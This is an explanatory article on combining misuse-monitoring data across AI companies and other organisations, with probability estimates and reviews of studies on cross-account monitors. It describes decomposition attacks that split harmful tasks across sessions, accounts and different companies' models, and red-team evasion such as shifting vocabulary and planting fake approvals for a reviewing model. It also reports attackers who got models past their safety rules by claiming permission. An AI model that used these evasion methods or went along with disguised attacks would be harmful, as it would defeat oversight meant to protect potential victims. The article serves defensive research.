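# Combining monitoring data across organisations to detect patterns that no single monitor can see

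## What one monitor can and cannot see

AI companies, online platforms, banks and network operators keep records of activity on their systems, such as conversations with an AI model, payments and network log entries, and search them for signs of harm. Each organisation normally searches only its own records, but some harmful activity is spread across several organisations and looks ordinary to each of them. For example, a fraudster might move money through accounts at four banks, or an attacker might ask one company's AI model for one piece of a malicious program and another company's model for the next. A distributed pattern is one that someone can see only by combining records from several organisations.

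Combining records costs money, exposes private data and may reveal business secrets to competitors, so organisations need some idea of what they would gain. Elementary probability gives a fair estimate of both the gain in detection and the extra false alarms.

### How monitors work and how to score them

A monitor is a person or program that reads records of activity and flags what looks harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by which part of the record it reads, how often it gives a verdict, and how it scores what it reads. They tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The monitors gave suspicion scores, and a score above a set threshold counted as a flag.

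What a monitor reads and judges can matter more than how capable it is. In one of the two attacks that Pramod and colleagues studied, an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page, and the agent opens it and follows the instruction. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99 at telling these runs from harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52.

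Contracts and storage rules further limit what a monitor can see. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for customers who connect their own software to its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Approved customers can keep their content out of the logs, which the industry calls zero data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from organisations that previously had zero retention, though it has since let some of them keep zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the requirement exists because some attacks become visible only over many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through.

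Two numbers describe a monitor's performance. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. In the notation of *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), this is Pr(A | ¬I), the probability of an alarm A given no intrusion I. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both numbers, so either one means little without the other. Pramod and colleagues therefore hold the false positive rate below 10% and compare recall. They reason that a company can stop or review only a small part of its harmless traffic.

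A monitor also has to flag an attack early enough to stop it. In one of their transcripts, at message 25 an agent commits to sending a password-stealing email, and at message 68 it emails out the stolen data. A flag at message 71 is correct but too late to stop the data from being sent.

A third number, the base rate, is the share of all cases that are harmful. It depends on the traffic rather than the monitor, but it affects what share of the monitor's flags are correct. Researchers fill test collections with harmful examples, while real misuse is rare, so a monitor's flags will be correct less often in real use than in tests.

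### Parts that are harmless alone

Suppose two companies each watch a stream of events, and every event is either heads or tails. In ordinary traffic, the two streams behave like independent fair coins. In harmful traffic, each stream still behaves like a fair coin, but the two always match.

Each company sees a fair coin whether the traffic is harmful or harmless. Any rule it applies will flag both kinds equally often, so its recall will equal its false positive rate. More data of its own or a better program would not help, because the difference shows up only when the two streams are compared. Someone who sees both streams can detect harmful traffic by counting matches. Ten matches in a row have a chance of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, in ordinary traffic and are certain in harmful traffic, so the rule "flag ten matches in a row" has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

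Real fragments are seldom this clean, since most carry a faint trace of their purpose, but attackers try to make them so. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Pramod and colleagues used harmful tasks split into three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse spread over many sessions with an AI model, reports that monitors which judge each session separately fail because no single session contains the harmful goal. Conversations can have the same structure without anyone planning it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, although the whole conversation can.

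Anthropic faced a small version of the coin problem in its own defences. Its first "constitutional classifiers", programs that block dangerous exchanges, judged the user's input and the model's output separately. Attackers got the model to write "food flavorings" when it meant chemical reagents, so the output looked like cookery when read alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company replaced the two classifiers with one that read both sides, and that successful attacks by human testers fell by more than half. The new classifier needed 50% more computation. Two companies that each held half of the evidence could not combine it as freely as Anthropic, which held both halves.

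### Behaviour too rare for one firm

A pattern can also go undetected because no single firm sees it often enough. Suppose a behaviour occurs once per million sessions, and ten firms each handle 500,000 sessions a month. Because one sighting could be a glitch or a prank, each firm opens an inquiry only after three in the same month.

A firm should expect half a sighting a month. For rare independent events, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k sightings as e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number. With λ = 0.5, the chance of three or more is

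1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125) ≈ 1.4%.

Even the chance that at least one of the ten firms gets there is only about 13%. If the firms count together, λ is 5, and the chance becomes

1 − e^(−5) × (1 + 5 + 12.5) ≈ 87%.

A single firm could wait, but it would need ten months to see as many sessions. It could also act on the first sighting, which would trigger an inquiry in 39% of months, and it would then have to look into every other oddity that turned up once.

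Combining counts also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an innocent behaviour looks the same to the monitors and occurs once per ten million sessions. The chance that one firm would count at least three cases in a month is about 1 in 50,000, but for the ten firms together it is 1.4%. Combining counts is still worthwhile in this example, but firms that do so should set a new threshold for the larger traffic instead of keeping the one they used alone.

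Published figures suggest that serious cases are this scarce in some settings. OpenAI uses a monitor to check the AI agents that write code for its own staff. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity from real use. A company with a hundredth of that traffic might have collected ten moderate alerts, perhaps most of them from its own staff's tests, and learned very little.

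### Evidence that is weak everywhere

In the third situation, every monitor picks up some evidence, but never enough to act on. Suppose nine monitors each give a case a score. For harmless cases the scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and for harmful cases they average 1, so the two groups overlap heavily.

Each monitor's false positive rate is set at 0.1%, which on a bell curve puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average. The average harmful case scores 1 standard deviation above the harmless average, so random error must add at least another 2.09 for a harmful case to be flagged, which happens about 2% of the time. Adding the nine monitors' scores makes the difference between harmful and harmless cases nine times as large but the random scatter only three times as large, because independent errors partly cancel and their spread increases with the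 square root of their number. The sum therefore separates the two groups by three standard deviations instead of one. With the threshold still at 3.09, random error needs to add only 0.09, and recall rises to about 46%.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) adds up moderate suspicion scores from different accounts at one company in this way.

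This result depends heavily on the nine scores being independent. If they have a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, recall at the same false positive rate falls from 46% to about 20%. At a correlation of 0.5 it is about 4%, hardly better than one monitor alone. The scores could easily be correlated if the nine firms buy the same detection software or all mistake the same holiday rush for an attack. Engineers who combine readings from many sensors have long treated correlation as a separate problem, and the research overview in *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (2025) lists work on correlated observations separately from work on independent ones.

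### False alarms and false matches

All three examples concern how often a monitor catches a harmful case. The people who deal with the flags need to know how many of them are right.

On a service with 10 million accounts, 100 of them hostile, a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 90 hostile accounts and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. At a recall of 46% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined score from the last example would have a larger share of correct flags, but staff would still have to pick out 46 hostile accounts from about 10,000 harmless ones.

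People tend to look at the low error rate and forget how rare the harmful cases are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied this to computer security in 2000, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people. Even if the test misses nobody, only about one positive result in a hundred is a real case. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a program for detecting malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning systems for detecting intrusions still wrongly flagged around one harmless event in a hundred, and that rare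 exceptions managed one in a thousand.

AI developers have done better than that on some narrow tasks. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on their successor, says this rate and the computation required limited how far the company could use them. The successor brought the rate down to 0.05% in a month of real traffic. It screens every query with a light check and sends only those flagged to a more accurate check that needs more computation, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation without the customer noticing. But 0.05% is a rate per query. If the errors were independent, a harmless user with a hundred queries would have about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful refusal, and a rule that counted every such refusal against the account would soon affect a large share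 of honest customers.

The acceptable number of false positives depends on what happens after a flag. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* favours accepting more false positives, which human analysts then sift, over the risk of missing an attack. That is reasonable when a flag leads only to a second look inside one company, but much less reasonable when the company shares the flag with nine others that may each close the customer's account. In an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) name low false positive rates as a goal for further work on monitoring users, and warn that hostile users can escape notice by opening several accounts.

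Multiple accounts create the other large difficulty, which is linking: deciding whether records held by different organisations belong to the same actor or campaign. Within one company, the account number is usually enough to link records, but even there it can fail. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) proposes a defence that remembers a user's past requests, but acknowledges that it assumes a stable identifier such as an account. An attacker can rotate between accounts, although each new one takes effort to set up and verify, and the switching may itself look unusual.

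Two companies have no common account number, so an analyst might match accounts by writing style, working hours and choice of topics. If each company has a million accounts, there are a trillion possible pairs. Even a superb method that wrongly matched only one unrelated pair in a million would produce a million false matches. If 100 people hold accounts with both companies for a hostile purpose, the true matches would be lost among the false ones. The coin example has the same problem. Ten matches in a row looked like strong evidence about one pair of streams that somebody had already picked out. Across a trillion pairs, chance alone would produce nearly a billion such runs, and the analyst would need about forty matches in a row before expecting fewer than one false result.

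If accounts share an identifier, such as a phone number, payment card or email address, the analyst can look up matches instead of making the trillion comparisons. But these identifiers are among the most sensitive details a company holds, and a careful attacker will use different ones at each service. The analyst can instead shorten the lists. If each company submits only its thousand most suspicious accounts, a million pairs remain, and the rule of ten matches gives about a thousand false results, which a team could work through. However, this search covers only accounts that a company already found suspicious.

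### Three ways to combine data

Indicator sharing is the arrangement that discloses the least. An indicator is a short piece of evidence already judged suspicious, such as an internet address, an account name or the fingerprint of a file. Organisations exchange indicators and keep the underlying records to themselves. Each recipient searches its own records for the indicator, including records it never flagged, so one company's discovery can expose activity that others had overlooked. This may be all that defenders need against an attacker who reuses the same address or file everywhere.

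Indicator sharing requires somebody to flag something first. In the coin example, nobody has a reason to, because heads are as common in harmless traffic as in harmful traffic. Ten companies could exchange indicators for years without learning that two of their streams always match. Indicator sharing works better for the rare behaviour, because each sighting stands out. It works as well as a joint count, provided that firms report single sightings rather than waiting for the three that would justify their own inquiry.

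Weak evidence lies in between, and much of its value is lost when a monitor reports only "suspicious" or "not suspicious". *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes two ways to combine data from a group of sensors. Each sensor can send a yes-or-no verdict, which the centre counts, or it can send its actual reading. With the nine monitors and an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, summing the scores gives a recall of 46%. Recall is only about 3% if each monitor sends just what it would have flagged by itself and one flag is enough to raise the alarm. At the same overall false positive rate, recall reaches about 25% if each monitor reports every case that scores above 1 and the centre acts when six of the nine agree. But each monitor then reports 16% of its harmless cases, so the firms hand over a large part of their ordinary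 customers' activity and indicator sharing loses most of its privacy advantage.

In record pooling, organisations put the records themselves, including unflagged ones, in one place for analysis. The analyst can count matches, add up sightings and sum weak scores, and can also look for patterns that nobody had in mind when the collection began. Somebody has to keep the records long enough for this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can run over many sessions and accounts. A pool that is useful to an analyst is also attractive to thieves and competitors, and most of the people whose records it holds have done nothing wrong.

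With joint computation, organisations compute a result over all their records without showing the records to one another. The ten firms with the rare behaviour could do it almost by hand. The first firm adds a large secret random number to its count of sightings and passes the sum to the second, which adds its own count and passes the new sum on. When the sum returns to the first firm, it subtracts the secret number and announces the total. The other firms see only figures that look random. If the total is five, all ten know that an inquiry is due, but nobody knows whose customers prompted it. The scheme is weak against collusion, since a firm's two neighbours can compare their figures and work out its count. Stronger cryptographic methods include private set intersection, which two organisations can use to find the entries their lists have in common. All of these methods can answer only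 a question that the parties agreed on beforehand, and they leave the linking problem unsolved, because encryption does not reveal which records belong together.

AI developers have begun to design ways of analysing customers' records without giving their own staff automatic access to them. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage under keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which the company's staff receive the category and severity of an alert, and see the content only if the customer chooses to share it. Anthropic's plan also lets customers keep the records, and sends flags straight to the customer's own reviewers. Each system monitors only the use of one developer's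 own models, and neither combines records from different developers.

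## Attacks split across accounts at one company

A company that runs an AI model already holds the records of nearly all its accounts, except those of customers whose data it has agreed not to keep. It can combine these records without involving a competitor. Attackers have still made considerable progress by dividing their work between sessions and accounts.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software with the Claude models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The attackers'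 software kept track of the whole operation, gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and combined the results. The attackers also told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defences.

Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" triggered detection. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, often several a second, and that rate can stand out even if no single request does. Investigators seem to have done most of the linking afterwards. Over the next ten days they mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Brown and colleagues say Anthropic stitched together evidence from separate sessions, which describes the investigation better than the initial detection. Anthropic does not explain how its investigators matched one session with another, so the case is weak evidence about how hard linking is.

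Ten days is a long time compared with the pace of the attack. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. In response, the company began work on early detection of autonomous attacks and on new ways to investigate operations spread over many sessions. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it called for more sharing of threat information across the industry. It already gets some leads from outside, and its *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools.

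According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the method has since spread to every class of attacker that the company investigated up to August 2026, from state services to lone individuals. One group of criminals stole a victim's API key, the credential that lets a customer's software use an AI model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. An account used in an attack may therefore belong to one of the attackers' victims.

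### How monitors of single transcripts cope

Several recent experiments have measured how much a monitor misses when it reads one transcript at a time. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) split 253 harmful tasks into an average of six parts each and showed the parts one by one to three guard models, which are AI models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. If the other 3% fell at random, a six-part task would have about a 17% chance of being flagged at least once. The researchers designed the parts to look innocent, so a careless attacker would be flagged more often.

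Monitors do much better when all the parts of an attack are in one transcript. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, most monitors then caught between 78% and 96% of split tasks, at a false positive rate of up to 10%. But even the best monitor raised its first flag at the right time, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack, in only about half of the cases. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on harmless preparatory steps.

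*Magnet* tests a way to detect an attack when one user spreads its parts over separate sessions. Experts list the components that a known type of attack requires, and an AI model then reads each session and marks which of them the user obtained. The system adds each new component to a running list for that user, and flags the user once the list covers enough of an attack. In 336 test scenarios, the running list had a recall of 75.0%, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. About 95% of the flags were correct with either method.

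The running list never shrinks, so an attacker cannot dilute it with harmless sessions. But it finds only attacks that an expert has broken down in advance, and it assumes the attacker keeps one user name. Isak and Dressman, who designed it, suggest using payment details and device data as links, because these are harder to spread over many accounts.

Monitors of single transcripts are also improving. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*) trained a small program to detect misuse from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. The program caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while an AI model that read the text caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless transcripts. But even a perfect monitor of single transcripts could not distinguish part of an attack from identical honest work.

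### Clustering conversations after the fact

Anthropic was grouping conversations from different accounts well before the espionage campaign. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that sorts a large batch of stored conversations by topic. An AI model summarises each conversation, and a second program turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system then groups similar embeddings into clusters, and an AI model writes a title and description for each cluster. An analyst browses the clusters for anything odd. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

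In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated spam operation and removed it. In another cluster, many accounts used the same long, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio could group such conversations even when their wording differed too much for a text-matching search to find them.

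These discoveries relied on weaker privacy protections than Clio normally uses. For ordinary research, Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, and an AI model removes any cluster description that contains private information. Anthropic switches off both protections for safety work because its staff need to trace clusters back to accounts, but it restricts the results to a few authorised people. It also excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

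Clio analyses past conversations offline, so it is more useful against spam, which does its damage slowly, than against an attacker who can copy a database in an afternoon.

### A monitor that reads across accounts

Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, built a monitor that clusters conversations as they arrive. To test it, they first built an attack in which one AI model divides a hacking exercise into parts and gives them to copies of a stronger model under different accounts. No copy receives the whole exercise. The coordinating model solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them with this help. An attacker can therefore get substantial help from a strong model without revealing the aim to it.

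An ordinary monitor, which read one transcript at a time, caught nearly every attack contained in a single conversation. At similar settings, it caught only about 20% of attacks split across accounts, and the attackers could take more than twice as many actions before it detected them.

The new monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, using the same kind of single-transcript monitor. It immediately refuses any request with a very high score. A program then turns the request and its context into an embedding.

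Next, the monitor assigns the request to a cluster. Comparing the request with every earlier transcript would take too long, so the monitor compares it with the average embedding, or centre, of each cluster, since there are far fewer clusters than transcripts. It finds the centre c with the highest similarity to the request's embedding e, computed as the dot product e·c. If this similarity reaches a set threshold, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly towards it. Otherwise, the request starts a new cluster.

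The monitor keeps a list of each cluster's most suspicious entries, without duplicates, and adds up the highest few scores. The cluster qualifies for review if the total passes a threshold and enough entries are at least moderately suspicious. For example, a monitor might refuse single requests that score above 0.8 and review a cluster when its top five scores add up to more than 2. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.5, would all pass individually, but their total of 2.5 would trigger a review. A single request that scores high, but not high enough to be refused, also triggers a review.

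For the review, a second AI model reads the current request together with the most suspicious entries in the cluster, including text from other accounts. It is instructed to give more weight to suspicious steps that appear in several sessions than to repetition within one session. It then allows or refuses the current request. The monitor calls the second model so rarely that about 99% of requests pass with almost no added delay.

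### What the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in a stream of harmless conversations taken from published records of coding agents and web assistants. One version of the stream had 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and the other had 100. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

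| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Single transcript | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single transcript | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Single transcript | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The monitor that read across accounts had higher recall than the single-transcript monitor at both scales. Its recall fell from over 80% to 65.8% in the larger stream, but much of that drop reflects a stricter setting. The single-transcript monitor's recall also fell, from 75% to 55%, even though it assesses each conversation separately and the number of others does not affect its result.

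Reading across accounts also caught attacks sooner. At 85% recall, time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a single-transcript monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. The researchers counted a missed attack as lasting its full length, so some of this gain comes from missing fewer attacks.

The false positive rates are too high for a busy service. At a rate of 1.47%, a company with a million harmless conversations a day would disrupt 14,700 of them and still miss a third of the attacks. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, to score requests and review clusters. Stronger monitors such as the one by Alfano and colleagues would probably improve these figures, though they would also improve the single-transcript monitor.

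All the attacks in the test were security exercises, while the harmless traffic was mostly ordinary software and web work, so a monitor could do fairly well by picking out the conversations about security. Real traffic includes many security professionals who do the same things with permission, and the experiment does little to show how often the monitor would refuse them. One coordinating program also wrote the instructions for all the parts of an attack, so the instructions may be more alike than if several people had written them.

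### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and the cluster each request joined, which a real attacker could not. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

The exercise exposed two weaknesses. Changes in vocabulary could scatter the parts of one attack across neighbouring clusters, so no cluster gathered enough evidence for a prompt review. Ambiguous examples also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers responded by letting the monitor consult several related clusters at once, removing duplicates, and ranking the stored examples before a review.

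Some attackers tried to mislead the second model by planting false evidence, such as fake approvals, in the text it would read. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within a single conversation.

To the researchers' surprise, the monitor helped against ordinary jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. It helped because people looking for a jailbreak try many versions of the same trick, often under new user names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions, while extra material within one conversation helped only up to a few thousand words. The six people in the test spent two months on a fixed set of exercises, so they probably repeated themselves more than an attacker with one target and one plan would. Brown and colleagues say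 that an attacker who works hard enough at disguise can still complete part of a task.

### Honest users who ask for the same things

The monitor needs the parts of an attack to resemble one another more than they resemble everyone else's requests. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further by assuming that the company has no account data at all. It trains one program to give similar embeddings to parts that serve the same harmful aim, even when their subjects differ. A second program, not trained on this task, guards against flagging people who merely share an interest in a topic. On a constructed stream of requests, the system caught over 76% of split harmful aims at a false positive rate below 0.2%.

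That result depends on what the harmless users in the stream ask for. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) filled the stream with honest requests for the same pieces of software that the attacks required. They found that neither TwinGate nor a design adapted from Brown and colleagues stopped any attack while staying within strict limits on false refusals. A company can see from a request's content what the answer would provide, but not who will combine it with other answers, so it needs other evidence that accounts belong together.

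### More records also mean more harmless traffic

Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The share of harmless conversations disrupted shows this better than the gap in recall. To catch 85% of attacks, the monitor had to disrupt 4.30% of harmless conversations in the larger stream, compared with roughly 2.4% to 3.1% for similar recall in the smaller one. The gap in recall was 6 to 12 percentage points in the smaller stream and about 11 in the larger one, but at different false positive rates, so the two are hard to compare.

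One likely reason is that the monitor adds up the highest scores in each cluster, and these rise with cluster size even when every request is harmless. If harmless requests' scores follow a bell curve, the five highest average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in a cluster of 50 and about 2.6 in a cluster of 500. The company must raise its threshold to avoid reviewing every large cluster, and an attack that left five moderate scores may then fall below it.

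Companies that pooled their records would face the same problem. Suppose ten AI developers of equal size combine all their conversations, and an attacker has divided a task into ten parts. If the attacker gave one part to each developer, each developer's own records would contain only one part, while the pool would contain all ten. The ratio of harmless to harmful conversations would be the same in the pool as at each company. If the attacker used only one developer, that developer would already have all ten parts, and pooling would only mix them with ten times as much harmless traffic, the same increase as between the two streams in the experiment.

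The value of pooling data therefore depends on how many attacks cross from one company to another. A developer could run its own monitor alongside the pooled one to avoid getting worse at detecting attacks confined to its own models, but its customers would then face false alarms from both.

The developers could also shrink the pool by contributing only conversations above a modest suspicion score. Brown and colleagues found that their method works best when the defender can filter the traffic first. But a filter would probably discard most parts like those in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, because the guard models labelled those parts harmless.

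The developers would also have to agree on how to compute scores and embeddings, since a score of 0.5 from one company's monitor may mean something different from 0.5 at another. Privacy is a harder obstacle, because the second model compares passages from several customers' conversations to reach its verdict. Brown and colleagues assumed a single operator that already held all of those conversations. If companies pooled their data, at least one would have to send its customers' passages outside its own systems or find a way to run the review without showing them to anyone else.

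## Tasks divided between the AI models of different companies

An attacker can also divide a task between the models of several companies. Developers usually test their models one at a time, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* how this can mislead them. A strong model may refuse a harmful task that it could do, and a weak model may attempt the task but fail, so each looks safe alone. An attacker with access to both can send the difficult but harmless parts to the strong model and the easy but harmful parts to the weak one. The strong model never produces anything harmful, so the attacker does not have to trick it into breaking its rules.

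Their definition of an attack covers any number of models. On each turn the attacker picks a model and writes a prompt for it, knowing all the earlier prompts and outputs. The attacker wins by getting, within a fixed number of turns, an output that passes a test such as "this program works and contains the intended flaw".

### Two ways of dividing the work

Jones and colleagues tried four kinds of task: writing programs with a deliberate security flaw, making explicit images, writing hacking scripts, and writing tweets to turn particular readers against a politician. For the first two, a person decided how to divide the work. The strong model wrote a secure program or made a non-explicit image, and the weak model then altered it.

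The other two tasks are harder to divide by hand, so the weak model did the planning. It proposed three harmless tasks that resembled the harmful one, and the strong model solved them. The weak model then used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task.

| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a deliberate flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
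| Explicit images of unrealistic scenes (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

When the researchers tested a single model on both the whole task and a divided version, the table gives the better result. When Llama did every part of the divided programming task itself, its success rate rose only from 2.0% to 3.3%, so nearly all of the improvement came from Claude's help. Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus also did better together than either did alone on the tweets, which the researchers tested on simulated readers.

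Other pairs gained less. Mixtral 8x7B wrote flawed programs 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 judged the programs and scripts, and all of these models are now old, so the exact figures don't reliably indicate what an attacker could do today.

In the programming task, Anthropic's records would contain only a request such as one for a safe way to upload files to a website, which honest programmers also ask for. The request to add a flaw went to the weak model. Anyone can download the weak models in this experiment and run them privately, so there may be no second company with records.

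If a second company had hosted the weak model, that company would have received an openly harmful request and could have flagged it on its own. It would also have received the program Claude wrote, because the attacker had to paste it in for editing. The two companies could have linked the accounts by comparing fingerprints of the text, but only if Anthropic had kept its model's outputs and the attacker had not rewritten the program first.

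### A defence that remembers each user

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested both this kind of attack and a defence against it in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, earlier titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. They measured uplift, the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with a strong model's help minus the share a weak model completes alone. Measuring it requires tasks that the weak model fails and the strong model refuses. From 4,800 candidate questions, they kept 50 on biology that met both conditions, along with some on cybersecurity.

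The attacker used a small downloadable model to break each question into harmless-looking ones, sent those to the strong model, and had the small model assemble an answer from the replies. When the researchers put the biology questions directly to OpenAI's GPT-5, it answered only 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. Dividing the questions raised this to 45%, or 51% after the researchers trained the small model to divide tasks better, compared with 19% for the most successful jailbreak.

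Dividing the questions had no such advantage against models that refused less. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, jailbreaks reached 89% and the better version of the divided attack reached 82%. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the right answers were guesses, and building a working weapon takes much more than answering such questions correctly.

A monitor that judged each request separately scored 0.76 on the divided requests, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, even after training on examples of the same attack. If a monitor stores only each user's latest requests, an attacker can add harmless requests until the revealing ones are no longer stored. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a user's whole history and had an AI model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Adding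 harmless requests still raised the false positive rate considerably.

This memory covers one user at one company. The researchers allowed the attacker 12 requests to the strong model for each question. If an attacker spread these evenly over four companies, each company would have only three requests by which to judge the user. The companies could rebuild the list by pooling every user's most suspicious requests, but they would first have to know that the four accounts belonged to the same person. The experiment used one strong model at a time, so it does not show how much splitting the requests would weaken detection or how much of that loss pooling would reverse.

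### Logs from attackers' own machines

AI agents that write code often keep logs on the machine where they run. If an attacker uses several companies' agents on one machine, that machine may hold a fuller record of the attack than any of the companies has.

Cisco's security research group, Talos, published a study of such logs in August 2026. The logs came from attackers' machines running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor, a coding tool that can use models from several companies. A Talos researcher told Axios that the attackers had exposed the logs online by mistake. Axios first reported the study in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

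Talos calls its collection of logs "a significant corpus" but does not give the number of logs or attackers. It discusses about ten operations in detail. It had 64 sessions from one Portuguese-speaking operator, five from a bulk-email business, and two very long ones from a Chinese-speaking operator, in which the AI agent took more than 4,200 actions. For a French-speaking attacker, it had instruction files, tools and stolen data, but no conversations. Careful attackers are less likely to leave their logs exposed, so the collection probably overrepresents careless ones.

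Many of the attackers got past a model's safety rules simply by claiming to have permission. Others split risky work across sessions and files. The most elaborate example was Hephaestus, a toolkit that broke into computer networks without human help. It used 15 written procedures and more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the whole aim. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

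Talos reports that safety rules failed across models and platforms, but none of its cases clearly shows an attacker dividing one job between several companies' models. In the closest case, a Spanish-speaking attacker was looking for flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When one model refused some requests, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. If a company hosted the first model, its records would contain the refused requests but no sign that the attack went ahead.

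The study also suggests that account details could mislead companies that tried to link their records. According to Axios, some attackers seemed to be using stolen business accounts. The Chinese-speaking operator tried to get free use of a gateway, a service that passes its customers' requests to several AI companies and handles the billing. Each AI company might then see only the gateway's account, not the person behind it. Whoever runs the gateway could see one customer's requests to all the companies, so might be better placed than any of them to run a monitor across their models.

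OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (2026) describes an attacker who used two companies' agents. The attacker had taken over a server to use as a base for further attacks, and someone copied the attacker's files before cleaning the server. The files held more than 1,000 sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

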